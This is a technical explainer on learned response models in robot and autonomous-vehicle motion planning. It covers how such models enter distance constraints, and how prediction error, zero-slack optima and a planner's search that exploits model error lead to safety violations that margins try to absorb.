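# Learned models of other agents' reactions in motion planning: how they break safety constraints and why planners add margins

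## What is a learned response model, and why would a planner use one?

Robots and automated vehicles that share space with people must choose their own motion while predicting how others will move, and others often react to what the machine does. For example, a driver brakes because another car has started to cut in, or a pedestrian steps aside because a delivery robot keeps coming. In motion planning, the branch of robotics that computes how a machine should move, a *response model* is a function that takes the machine's planned motion and predicts how someone else will move in reply. When engineers fit the function to data instead of writing it by hand, it is a *learned* response model. Such models matter most in dense traffic and crowds, where a planner that ignores reactions tends to get stuck. However, the distance the machine keeps from others then depends on a prediction of their behaviour,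 which can be wrong.

### A merge into a gap that does not exist yet

A car on a motorway slip road is trying to merge into slow, packed traffic. All the cars are 5 metres long, and those in the main lane move at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) with 3 metres between bumpers. The merging car must keep 1 metre clear at each end, so it needs a gap of 7 metres. The missing 4 metres will open up if the driver behind the chosen spot slows steadily to 2 metres per second over two seconds, then holds that speed for one more.

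The round numbers are illustrative, but published tests are similar. *Learning Interaction-aware Guidance Policies for Motion Planning in Dense Traffic Scenarios* (Brito, Agarwal and Alonso-Mora, 2021) describes simulated ramp merges among 5-metre vehicles travelling at 3 to 4 metres per second, and reports initial gaps of at most 2 metres.

The merging car is the *ego agent*, the robot or vehicle whose motion the software plans. The car behind the gap, with its driver, is the *second agent*, another vehicle, robot or person whose motion the planner does not control. The software in the ego agent is typically a *receding-horizon planner*, also called a model predictive controller (MPC). It optimises a short trajectory, executes the first step, takes new measurements and plans again. In the simulations of Brito and colleagues, the trajectory covered 1.5 seconds in 15 steps, and the car braked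 if the planning problem was *infeasible*, meaning that no trajectory satisfied all the constraints.

One of those constraints is the *distance constraint*, an inequality requiring the two agents to stay at least a set distance apart at every planned step. A *distance violation* occurs when the separation falls below that distance, whether or not the agents touch. The planner has the second agent's current position but not its future ones, so it can only check the constraint against predicted positions. The result of the check therefore depends on how those positions are predicted.

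### Three treatments of the driver behind

The simplest source is a fixed forecast, such as the driver behind continuing at constant speed. In the merge, this forecast puts the gap at 3 metres now, in one second and in three seconds, whatever the ego agent does. No plan that enters the lane meets the distance constraint, so the ego agent waits at the end of the ramp. A better fixed forecast will not help much. Börve (2026), in *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control*, attributes the problem to the usual software architecture, which runs prediction before planning, so the ego plan cannot influence the forecast.

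A fixed forecast is not reliably cautious either, because it is wrong when a driver closes the gap as well as when a driver opens it. Brito and colleagues tested a planner that used distance constraints and forecast that other drivers would keep a constant speed. Those drivers varied in how willing they were to yield. At its best setting, the planner completed 62% of the manoeuvres, collided in 22% and ran out of time in 16%. Tuning it to drive faster and hold its speed more firmly cut the timeouts to 1% but raised the collisions to 46%.

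A worst-case planner replaces the single forecast with every motion the second agent could physically make, and keeps clear of them all. If the assumed limits on acceleration and steering are right, the plan is safe. But in the merge, the driver could speed up by 1 metre per second every second, which would close a 3-metre gap in about two and a half seconds. So the ego agent stays on the ramp again, this time to avoid a motion the driver probably won't make. Brito and colleagues describe such safety methods as highly conservative in dense environments, and Börve cites a more general argument that moving in an uncertain environment carries a risk that only standing still removes.

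With a response model, the prediction depends on the plan. If the ego agent stays on the ramp, the predicted gap remains 3 metres. If it drifts towards the lane, the model may predict that the driver behind will slow down, widening the gap to 7 metres after three seconds. The planner can compare these predictions and choose to drift. Human drivers often do the same. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who nudges towards the next lane to make a trailing car yield.

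If the driver does not yield, the plan has put a 5-metre car into a 3-metre gap. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of failure, "underconfident" and "overconfident". Underconfident planners hang back because they leave out their own influence on others. Planners are overconfident when they treat the other driver as if under their control, and they commit to manoeuvres from which they may not be able to recover.

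Distelzweig and colleagues offer a fairly direct measure of how much a planner can gain. They started with a planner that assumes constant speed for everyone else. They kept its candidate trajectories but added learned forecasts and a procedure in which each vehicle, including the ego agent, repeatedly re-weights its options to suit the others'. In 30 lane-change scenarios, with simulated traffic controlled by a learned driving model, the score rose from 63.4 to 70.0 out of 100. In a benchmark of mostly routine driving, it fell from 88.5 to 87.4. When the surrounding cars instead followed a simple hand-written driving rule, a variant of the method gained almost nothing on lane changes (84.1 against 84.5).

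Thirty scenarios is a small sample, and the learned forecasts were introduced together with the modelled reactions, so the reactions may not explain all of the improvement. Still, it makes sense that modelling reactions helps in merges and lane changes, when other drivers react somewhat as people do, and helps little on an open road.

### The freezing-robot problem

The main argument for modelling reactions comes from robots in crowds. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing-robot problem". Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Yet a workable path usually exists, as people walking through the same crowd show.

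*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that reducing the uncertainty in pedestrian forecasts cannot, in general, stop a robot from freezing, because the robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts. Researchers had suspected uncertainty because the area where a pedestrian might be grows over the few seconds of a forecast, and the areas for a dozen pedestrians soon fill a room. They therefore tried to shrink these areas with better models of individual walkers, or simply capped their size.

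Suppose the planner knows the exact future path of each of *n* people, and those paths stay the same whatever the robot does. The planner looks for the robot path with the lowest total of length and collision penalties. The floor area is fixed, so each extra person leaves less of it free, and even the best path's total rises as *n* grows. If the planner is uncertain where people will go, each person might be in more places, so more of the floor is dangerous and the best path can only get worse. Replanning at every step does not solve this, because the planner still faces the same crowd and still assumes that people will not react to the robot.

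This is more a packing argument than a theorem about any particular crowd, and Trautman grants that precise forecasts work when people are sparse enough. But a few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to cause trouble, because a planner that takes their paths as given must go all the way around them, even if they would move apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

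People get through crowds by making room for one another, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. To test whether a robot could rely on this, Trautman ran 488 trials in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. At densities near one person per square metre, that best planner performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. Merging from the slip road is the same problem with one driver instead of a crowd. If the planner assumes that the driver will not make room, it finds no gap to merge into.

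In the same thesis, Trautman rejects predicting the crowd's motion *given* the robot's path, which is what a response model does. If the model predicts that everyone will give way, the planner acts as if it controls the crowd, and the robot becomes obnoxious, overaggressive and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one agent among many and predicts all their motion jointly. When someone keeps walking straight ahead, the accumulating observations outweigh the initial expectation that the person will cooperate.

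The objection is a good one against assuming that every driver will yield, but a response model can also predict that a driver will refuse. For example, *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the human driver at a road crossing two options, braking or driving on, and makes the probability of each depend on the positions and speeds of both vehicles. Whether such a model predicts an actual refusal depends on how well it was fitted.

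### Why the response has to come from data

In principle, a planner could calculate the second agent's reaction instead of learning it. Suppose the second agent tries to minimise a cost that depends on things like delay, effort and closeness to other cars. Its *best response* is the motion that minimises this cost, given the ego agent's motion. *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) gives a simple example in which two agents start at the same point on a line. The ego agent wants to go right and the second agent wants to go left, and both agents' costs penalise effort and departures from a preferred spacing. With the paper's chosen weights, the second agent's best response to an ego velocity *v*₁ is *v*₂ = (*v*₁ − 1)/2, where negative values mean leftward motion. This formula is a complete response model, derived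 without any data. If the ego agent stands still, the second agent moves left at 0.5. If the ego agent moves right at 1/3, it creates part of the spacing itself, so the second agent moves left at only 1/3.

They did need the second agent's cost function, which a planner on a real road does not have. Vehicle physics is more or less common knowledge, since cars obey the same mechanics and an observer can estimate their limits from how they move. But aggressiveness, risk tolerance and hurry vary between drivers. Börve points out that two people may make drastically different decisions under identical external conditions. Brito and colleagues simulate this variation by giving each driver a random number, hidden from the ego agent, that determines how close to the lane the merging car must come before the driver starts leaving space for it. From the slip road, the ego agent cannot tell a generous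 driver from a stubborn one until it starts to merge.

Sensors and logs record how the ego agent moved and what the other car did, and from enough of these pairs a learning algorithm can estimate the other car's response without recovering the goals behind it. Rabbani and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this in a two-car racing simulation, using 27,067 trajectory samples, each half a second long. The network takes the second car's current state and the ego car's planned trajectory, and outputs a sequence of accelerations and steering angles for the second car. A standard vehicle model then turns these into positions, so the network cannot predict a motion that breaks the model's physics. Börve and colleagues use data only to learn whether a driver brakes or drives on, and take the vehicle physics and the way a driver carries out each action as known.

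A model fitted to human driving estimates what drivers did, including when they were distracted or misjudged a gap. Those drivers were not necessarily minimising any objective, so a learned response can differ from a best response. This is an advantage for a planner that shares the road with human drivers.

In the racing benchmark, planning with a learned response model was slower than repeatedly solving the opponent's optimisation problem, although one might expect evaluating a network to be quicker. The median time per successful plan was 0.84 seconds with the learned model and 0.24 seconds with the other method. Rabbani and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed, so the ranking could change. They argue for learning because the faster method requires full knowledge of the opponent's goals and constraints.

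### What the data cover, and what the margin is for

A fitted model reflects the examples it was trained on. The situations in those examples, and how often each occurs, make up the *training distribution*. For the racing network, it consists of close encounters on a curved track, and Rabbani and colleagues matched their tests to it by starting the two cars no more than 0.7 metres apart. For a merging model, it might be a year of recorded merges on a few motorways, with many polite drivers and some rude ones, but very few icy roads.

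An *out-of-distribution query* is a request for a prediction in a situation that the training data cover poorly or not at all. An unfamiliar road or unusual weather can produce one. The planner can also produce one, for example by requesting a prediction for a sharp cut-in from a model trained only on gentle merges. The model still returns a prediction, which looks like any other. Brito and colleagues warn that learned models can fail catastrophically in new scenarios, or when the training data are biased or unbalanced.

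Even in familiar situations, the predictions will be somewhat off, so planners often include a *safety margin*, which is distance added to the required distance to absorb prediction error. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*. Rabbani and colleagues recommend it for their own method, together with a check for out-of-distribution queries, because the method's safety depends directly on how accurate the learned response is and whether it suits the situation. The right margin depends on how large the errors can get, but a larger margin also requires more room. On the slip road, an extra half metre at each end raises the gap the car needs from 7 metres to 8, so the driver behind has to give up 5 metres instead of 4.

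## How does the model enter the planner's constraints?

On the slip road, the ego agent has to keep its distance from a driver whose motion depends on the plan it picks. Over *N* short time steps, the planner must choose *Z*₁, the ego agent's motion, to minimise a cost *J*₁(*Z*₁, *Z*₂), subject to:

- the ego dynamics, *x*₁(*k*+1) = *f*₁(*x*₁(*k*), *u*₁(*k*)), for every step *k* from 0 to *N* − 1
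- the distance constraint, ‖*p*₁(*k*) − *p*₂(*k*)‖ ≥ *d*, for every step *k* from 0 to *N*
- the response relation, *Z*₂ = *B*(*X*₁)

The subscript 1 marks the ego agent and 2 the second agent. At step *k*, *x*₁(*k*) is the ego agent's state, such as its position, heading and speed, and *u*₁(*k*) is its control input, such as acceleration and steering angle. *X*₁ is the list of planned states, and *Z*₁ is *X*₁ together with the control inputs. The vehicle model *f*₁ turns one state and one control input into the next state. The positions of the two agents are *p*₁(*k*) and *p*₂(*k*), the double bars mean straight-line distance, and *d* is the required distance. *B* is the response model, and *Z*₂ is the second agent's predicted motion. Real planners also limit speed, acceleration and steering, and keep the vehicle on the road.

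In the racing benchmark of Rabbani and colleagues, a plan has ten steps of 0.05 seconds and *d* is 0.25 metres. The cost rewards the ego car's progress along the track and penalises the other car's progress, so *Z*₂ appears in the cost as well as in the distance constraint. A wrong prediction in the cost makes the ego car race less well, while a wrong prediction in the distance constraint makes the planner keep its distance from a place where the other car will not be.

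### The response as an equality constraint

When both agents' costs are known, a solver can handle the conditions for each agent's optimal motion together. These Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require, roughly, that no small change to an agent's plan can lower its cost without breaking a constraint. Rabbani and colleagues keep the ego agent's conditions but replace the second agent's with the equation *Z*₂ − *B*(*X*₁) = 0. A standard numerical solver then adjusts the ego plan and the predicted motion together until all the equations hold.

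The network's last layer limits the predicted accelerations and steering angles to the range that the car can physically achieve. The predicted motion may still be wrong, and an error in an early steering angle affects every later position that the vehicle model computes.

The training procedure adds a subtler source of error. It penalises the network for predicting the wrong controls and positions, but also for any prediction that puts the second car within 0.25 metres of the ego plan, whatever the second car did in the data. This pushes the network towards predicting that the second car will keep clear, which is reasonable for racers who avoid collisions but probably makes its predictions optimistic for other drivers.

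### Holding the reaction fixed, or anticipating it

The solver needs a derivative to test whether a small change to the ego plan would lower the cost. It can calculate this derivative with *Z*₂ fixed or let *Z*₂ change as *B* predicts, and the two choices lead to different plans.

If *Z*₂ is fixed, the solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of motions in which neither agent could lower its own cost by changing only its own motion. If *Z*₂ changes with the plan, the solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The ego agent, the *leader*, commits to a motion first and relies on the second agent, the *follower*, to reply with its best response.

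The example of Rabbani and colleagues with two agents on a line is small enough to work through by hand. Both start at 0 and choose a velocity for one time unit, with the ego agent's goal at 1, the second agent's at −1 and a preferred spacing of 0.5. Their costs are:

- *J*₁ = ½(*v*₁ − 1)² + ½*v*₁² + (*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 0.5)²
- *J*₂ = ½(*v*₂ + 1)² + ½*v*₂² + (*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 0.5)²

In each cost, the first term penalises missing the goal, the second penalises effort and the third penalises a spacing other than 0.5. Holding *v*₂ fixed and setting the derivative of *J*₁ to zero gives 4*v*₁ − 2*v*₂ − 2 = 0. Combining this with the second agent's best response, *v*₂ = (*v*₁ − 1)/2, gives the Nash equilibrium, *v*₁ = 1/3 and *v*₂ = −1/3.

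To find the leader's solution, we substitute the best response into *J*₁ before differentiating. The spacing error *v*₁ − *v*₂ − 0.5 becomes *v*₁/2, so the cost is ½(*v*₁ − 1)² + ½*v*₁² + ¼*v*₁². Its derivative, 2.5*v*₁ − 1, is zero at *v*₁ = 0.4, and the second agent's best response is *v*₂ = −0.3.

At the Nash equilibrium, the agents end up 0.67 apart, which is already more than they prefer, and moving further right would widen the spacing. The leader still moves further right because it predicts that for every unit it moves, the second agent will move half a unit less to the left, so the spacing will grow by only half a unit. The leader's cost falls from 0.306 to 0.300, while the second agent's rises from 0.306 to 0.330. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) notes that, in general, there is always a leader's solution that costs the leader no more than the Nash equilibrium does.

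However, the ego agent gets this lower cost only if the second agent reacts as predicted. If the second agent stays at −1/3 while the ego agent moves at 0.4, the ego agent's cost is 0.314, which is higher than if it had not led.

The leader also needs to know more about the second agent. The Nash solution uses the predicted reaction to the chosen plan, whereas the leader's solution also uses the slope of the response, which is how much the reaction would change if the plan changed. Suppose a learned response model correctly predicts *v*₂ = −1/3 when *v*₁ = 1/3, but has a slope of 1 instead of ½. The Nash solution does not change. The leader, however, now predicts that the second agent will match any change in *v*₁ and keep the spacing constant, so it ignores spacing and picks *v*₁ = 0.5. Its real cost is then 0.313, again worse than at the Nash equilibrium. A network can fit recorded motions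 closely and still get slopes like this wrong.

An engineer can easily compute the leader's solution by accident. If the engineer gives a standard optimiser the cost *J*₁ and the constraint *v*₂ = (*v*₁ − 1)/2, and lets it choose both velocities, it will return 0.4, because it can change *v*₂ by changing *v*₁. To get 1/3, the engineer has to derive the ego agent's optimality conditions with *v*₂ held fixed and solve them together with the response equation, as Rabbani and colleagues do.

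They prove that if *B* is exact, any solution of their equations is a local Nash equilibrium. The proof has a small gap because they treat the KKT conditions as sufficient for a local minimum. With nonlinear dynamics and a distance constraint, a saddle point can also satisfy those conditions. When *B* is learned, they claim only an approximate equilibrium.

### What the two solutions mean on the road

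With a hard distance constraint, the leader can drive much more aggressively than in the one-step example. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) considers drivers who must avoid colliding but whose costs depend only on their own motion. If the leader fixes its whole trajectory in advance, it can ignore the collision constraint and leave the follower to satisfy it. The paper shows a slow car cutting in front of a fast one this way, and uses Nash equilibria instead because they produced more natural-looking driving.

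A Nash equilibrium does not let the ego agent shift the whole burden in this way, but the plan still depends on the predicted reaction. In one equilibrium of the merge, the ego agent could enter the lane while the driver behind slows down, since each action is a good response to the other. In another, the ego agent waits and the driver keeps going. If the response model predicts the first equilibrium but the driver is following the second, the plan satisfies the distance constraint for the driver's predicted motion but not for the actual motion.

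Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested mismatches of this kind with two tenth-scale cars approaching an intersection. The controllers calculated the other car's reaction from an assumed cost function, not a learned model. The cars crossed in order when one led and the other followed, but collided when both took the leader's role. They both stopped when both took the follower's role, and also when both used the Nash controller from symmetric starting positions.

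In simulation, the same pair of leaders supposedly got through safely because one yielded. But the smallest distance reported between the cars' centres in that run is 2.3 centimetres, too close for cars of that size to have missed each other. Kataria and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and hardware to noisy estimates of position and speed. The conflicting roles alone seem to me a sufficient cause.

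### How far a model error can move the plan

*Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) bounds the effect of a wrong response model. Its method alternates between querying the model for the second agent's motion and taking a small step that lowers the ego cost with that motion held fixed. If the model's error is at most ε for every possible ego plan, the plan ends up within a fixed multiple of ε of the true Nash equilibrium. In the one-step example, the multiple is two thirds, so a model that overestimates *v*₂ by 0.03 raises *v*₁ by 0.02.

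The multiple is small when the second agent's motion has little effect on the ego agent's best choice. In the paper's demonstration, two agents pull a cart in opposite directions, and a model error of about 3 can shift the ego agent's controls by at most 0.16. But the two agents' costs are barely coupled there, unlike in a tight merge.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that neither agent's choices restrict what the other is allowed to do. A distance constraint breaks this assumption, and the paper leaves such constraints to future work. So the bound limits how far the plan moves but does not show that the plan keeps the agents far enough apart. The bound also requires an error limit that holds for every plan the ego agent might consider, including plans unlike anything in the training data.

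### A recurrent network inside the planner

Equations that contain a neural network are awkward to solve. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that optimisers such as MPC improve a plan iteratively and need gradients, which makes it hard for them to use predictions that depend on the ego plan. Many planners therefore treat the network as a black box. They generate candidate plans, run the network on each one and keep the best.

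*Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* (Bae, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) puts a learned response model in the planner's constraints for a simulated lane change. A stopped vehicle blocks the ego car's lane, and the gaps in the next lane are shorter than a car. The response model is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and was originally built to predict how people walk in crowds.

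Every 0.4 seconds, the planner draws 32 random sequences of accelerations and steering angles covering the next 2.8 seconds and simulates each one step by step. At each step, the network predicts where the other cars will go next from the recent positions of all the cars. The planner then moves the ego car according to the candidate sequence and checks the distance constraint against the predicted positions. It discards the sequence if the constraint is violated and otherwise goes on to the next step, so later predictions can respond to the ego car's simulated motion. Finally, it picks the remaining sequence that minimizes its objective function.

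The planner covers each car with three circles and measures the smallest gap between a circle on one car and a circle on the other. A prediction error shifts the other car's circles, so the planner may keep a sequence it should have discarded, or discard a good one. Because the simulation runs step by step, an early error can affect every later prediction.

The network's errors were large for cars 4 metres long. On the training data, its predictions were off by 1.87 metres on average and by 2.64 metres at the last predicted step. Bae and colleagues left the test scenario out of the training data to see whether the network would carry over to a new scenario.

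Even so, the network helped the car merge. With drivers set to be uncooperative, the ego car changed lanes within the time limit in 81% of 100 simulations, compared with 48% when the planner assumed constant speeds and 89% when it had perfect predictions. But the car came slightly closer to the others with the network than with the constant-speed assumption. The smallest separation in each run averaged 0.30 metres with the network, 0.35 metres with constant speeds and 0.55 metres with perfect predictions.

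None of the runs had a collision, although Bae and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this. I think this is weak evidence of safety, because the simulator made every driver stop once another car was in the driver's path, which real drivers sometimes fail to do.

Later work tried both ways of using a network. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Analytic Integration of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Isele and colleagues, 2023) built the network's mathematics into the MPC problem itself. *IANN-MPPI* (Ryu, Sung and colleagues, 2025) returned to sampling and predicted the reactions to each sampled control sequence. In a third approach, *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, the planner optimises the other cars' motions along with its own but tries to keep them close to a learned forecast. This gives the planner some freedom to choose motions for them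 that favour its own plan.

### Several possible reactions to each plan

Comparing whole plans by their predicted reactions amounts to leading. In the one-step example, a planner that tried many values of *v*₁, looked up *v*₂ for each and kept the cheapest would settle on 0.4. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, share Trautman's worry that this can make a planner too aggressive. Their remedy is to predict several reactions to each plan, including unhelpful ones. The planner works as follows:

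1. It makes many random variations on its previous plan and runs each through the vehicle model to get a candidate trajectory.
2. For each candidate, a generative network simulates several possible futures for the surrounding cars. The network advances all the cars one step at a time, and each step depends on the ego car's candidate motion up to that point.
3. The planner weights each future by how probable the network considers it, and blurs each predicted position into a cloud of fixed width.
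4. From the share of each cloud that overlaps the ego car, it calculates a probability of collision at every step.
5. It adds a penalty to the candidate's cost in proportion to this probability, and a much larger one if the probability exceeds a threshold.
6. It averages the candidates, giving the cheapest ones the most weight, to get its new plan.

Here the distance constraint is part of the cost function, so a risky plan is penalized but still allowed. Prediction errors enter the cost through the probabilities. If the network assigns too low a probability to the driver refusing to yield, the estimated risk is too low and the large penalty never applies. If none of the sampled futures contains a refusal, only the width of the clouds, which the designers set by hand, can account for one.

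Two shortcuts add further errors. To save computing time, the planner groups similar candidates and queries the network about only one from each group, assuming that small changes in the plan cause small changes in the reaction. But a small change may be enough to alter a driver's decision about whether to yield. The averaging in the last step also produces a new plan, for which the network has made no prediction.

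Mustafa and colleagues simulated 20 on-ramp merges with drivers of varying cooperativeness. Three simpler planners with the same network and risk formula collided in 15% to 25% of runs because their predictions were too optimistic. One of these, which considered only the most likely reaction to each plan, collided in 20%. The full method had no collisions, but zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%.

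The full method also favours plans that make other drivers reveal their intentions. If the ego car moves assertively and the network predicts a clear decision to yield, the clouds concentrate in one place and the estimated risk falls. This is useful when the prediction is right, but if the network overestimates how readily drivers yield to an assertive car, the planner will underestimate the risk of assertive plans. This is the same error as the leader's wrong slope in the one-step example.

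A planner can instead represent the driver's intentions explicitly. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, use a hand-written response model in which each driver has a hidden type, cautious or aggressive. When the ego car might merge ahead, a cautious driver aims for a lower speed than the ego car's and opens a gap, while an aggressive driver aims for a higher speed and closes it. The planner starts with a probability for each type, updates it as it observes the driver, and plans over a branching tree of possible reactions. A neural network is used only to speed up the solver, by predicting decisions such as lane changes. The response model's errors come from its assumptions about drivers. For example, a driver looking at a phone fits neither type, but the planner still has to divide its probability between the two.

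## How does a model error become a distance violation?

If the car behind the gap brakes later than the response model predicted, it will be further forward than the ego plan allowed for. Whether the two cars then come too close depends on the size and direction of the error, and on how much spare room the plan left.

### Error and slack

The planner checks the distance constraint with *p*₂, the second agent's predicted position. Let *r*₂ be its real position at the same moment. A straight line is never longer than a detour, so going from *p*₁ to *p*₂ directly cannot be longer than going by way of *r*₂. Rearranging this gives:

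‖*p*₁ − *r*₂‖ ≥ ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖ − ‖*p*₂ − *r*₂‖

The true separation is at least the predicted separation minus the position error. A plan's *slack* is its predicted separation minus the required distance *d*, so a violation can occur only if the position error exceeds the slack. If the predicted separation is 9 metres and the required distance is 8, the slack is 1 metre, and an error of half a metre cannot cause a violation.

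An error larger than the slack does not always cause a distance violation, because direction matters. If the driver brakes harder than predicted, the error widens the gap. If the other car is predicted to be 8 metres away but ends up 1 metre to the side of that position, the separation is still about 8.06 metres. Errors are dangerous when the second agent ends up closer than predicted. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *optimistic* when the learned constraint is more lenient than the true one, and *pessimistic* when it is stricter. Its test problems are two chemical plants and a water network, but the mathematics also applies to a learned distance constraint.

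The inequality assumes that the ego agent follows its plan exactly. If it deviates from the plan, that error also reduces the slack.

In the racing benchmark of Rabbani and colleagues, the network's predicted positions had a root-mean-square error of 2.5 centimetres. Even an error this small can cause a distance violation if it exceeds the plan's slack, which is the planned distance minus the required minimum, and a plan can satisfy its constraint with no slack.

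### Why efficient plans have little slack

Suppose a plan keeps the ego car farther from the other car than the constraint requires at every step, and passing slightly closer would save time. The closer plan is better and still satisfies the constraint, so an optimiser keeps moving the car closer until it reaches the constraint or until moving closer no longer improves the plan. On an open road, moving closer rarely helps, but in a tight merge the optimiser usually stops only at the constraint.

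Optimised solutions often lie at the limit of a constraint in other fields too. *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) uses fast battery charging as a test because the best charging plan stays at the battery's limits until charging is finished. In one experiment by Thind and colleagues on two chemical plants, the learned constraint had practically no slack at 64% of the optimiser's solutions for one plant and 70% for the other.

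At zero slack, even a tiny error causes a violation if it is optimistic. If optimistic and pessimistic errors were equally common, about half of such plans would violate the true constraint. When Thind and colleagues added no margin, between 37% and 51% of the solutions violated it, depending on the problem. A more accurate model would make such violations smaller, but not necessarily rarer.

### A constructed merge

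This invented example uses different numbers from the slip road example. The ego car can merge with any firmness *a*, where 0 is very hesitant and larger values are firmer. If the other driver did not react, the merge would leave a gap of 10 − 4*a* metres. The driver's reaction adds to this gap. The required gap is 8 metres, and the planner favours large *a* because firm merges are quick.

The recorded merges cover firmness up to 1. In all of them, the reaction added 3*a* metres, so an engineer fits that formula, which matches the data perfectly. But the reaction never exceeds 3 metres, perhaps because drivers refuse to brake any harder. The recordings don't show this limit because the reaction only reaches 3 metres at *a* = 1.

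The model therefore predicts a gap of 10 − 4*a* + 3*a*, or 10 − *a* metres. When *a* is greater than 1, the true gap is 13 − 4*a* metres.

| Firmness *a* | Predicted gap (m) | Slack (m) | Error (m) | True gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.25 | 8.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

At *a* = 1, where the data end, the plan still has a metre of slack, so the constraint does not stop the planner there. The planner continues to *a* = 2, where the predicted gap is exactly 8 metres. The true gap is 5 metres, 3 metres less than required.

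Beyond *a* = 1, each extra unit of firmness reduces the slack by 1 metre and increases the error by 3 metres. The error equals the slack at *a* = 1.25, so that is the firmest merge that is actually safe. A margin could have stopped the planner there if the engineer had known how large to make it.

Testing the model on more merges of the same kind would have shown zero error, because the model is wrong only at values of *a* that the drivers in the data never used.

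### How the search favours optimistic errors

The model in that example was exact wherever it had data. A model with small random errors can also mislead a planner, because the planner tends to choose plans whose gaps the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 32 candidate plans, as the lane-change planner of Bae and colleagues does, and all of them would leave the same true gap. The predicted gaps scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of half a metre. The error averages zero across all candidates, but for the plan with the largest predicted gap, the model overestimates the gap by about 1 metre on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average overestimate for that plan is about 1.6 metres. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the effect is weaker in a real planner.

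A distance constraint has much the same effect. A plan that would actually leave a gap of 7 metres can pass an 8-metre check only if the model overestimates the gap by at least a metre. The model therefore overestimates the gap for every unsafe plan that passes, and some of these plans will be the quickest available.

Thind and colleagues prove that accuracy at random points does not limit how often the chosen solutions fail. In their construction, a solution is a pair of numbers *u* and *v* between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is *u* + *v* ≤ 1. The model leaves out *u*, so it only requires *v* ≤ 1. To allow for the error, the planner tightens this to *v* ≤ 1 − *q*, where *q* is a fixed margin. The objective favours large *v*, so the optimiser chooses *v* = 1 − *q*. If the objective also favours small *u*, the optimiser chooses *u* = 0 and the solution is safe. If it favours large *u*,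 the optimiser chooses *u* = 1, which breaks the true constraint for any *q* below 1. The model's errors at random points are the same in both cases, so measuring them cannot show which case applies.

In their experiments on the two chemical plants, they chose an allowance that covered the error at about 90% of random inputs, but it covered the error at as few as 17% of the optimiser's solutions. They then checked random points that were just as close to the constraint's limit. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher at these points than at the optimiser's solutions. The optimiser's choice of point therefore reduces coverage beyond any effect of closeness to the limit.

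#### Searching longer can make the plan worse

Robot planning researchers have known about this problem since at least 2019. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, published that year, describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack" on the planner's own model, meaning a search for inputs that make the model fail. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found a sequence of actions for which the learned model wrongly predicted that a humanoid robot would float in midair. The paper reports that planners exploit models most easily near abrupt changes, such as two bodies colliding. A driver's decision to yield or keep going is also fairly abrupt, so response models may have the same weakness.

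Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the problem develops during a search. Their simulated tasks have no second agent, but the planner relies on a learned model to predict what its actions will do. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples the next 300 around those. In one task, it must reach a goal through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round of sampling. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

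After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates from the same round was also present in their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% was, so the planner was choosing mostly based on model error.

The cause was a fault in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the planner exploited this mismatch by choosing oversized actions. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate was 82%. A check of the model's average accuracy had not revealed the fault.

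The effect does not always occur. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, while in the other seven it failed on between 14% and 68% of those problems.

The search method also matters. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested planners that follow the model's derivatives towards a lower predicted cost. In a simulated maze, these planners lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, whereas the cross-entropy method lowered both. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems with the cross-entropy method on a maze task. These results are a reason for caution about planners that differentiate through a learned response model, although neither paper tested such a planner.

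#### Familiar actions in unfamiliar combinations

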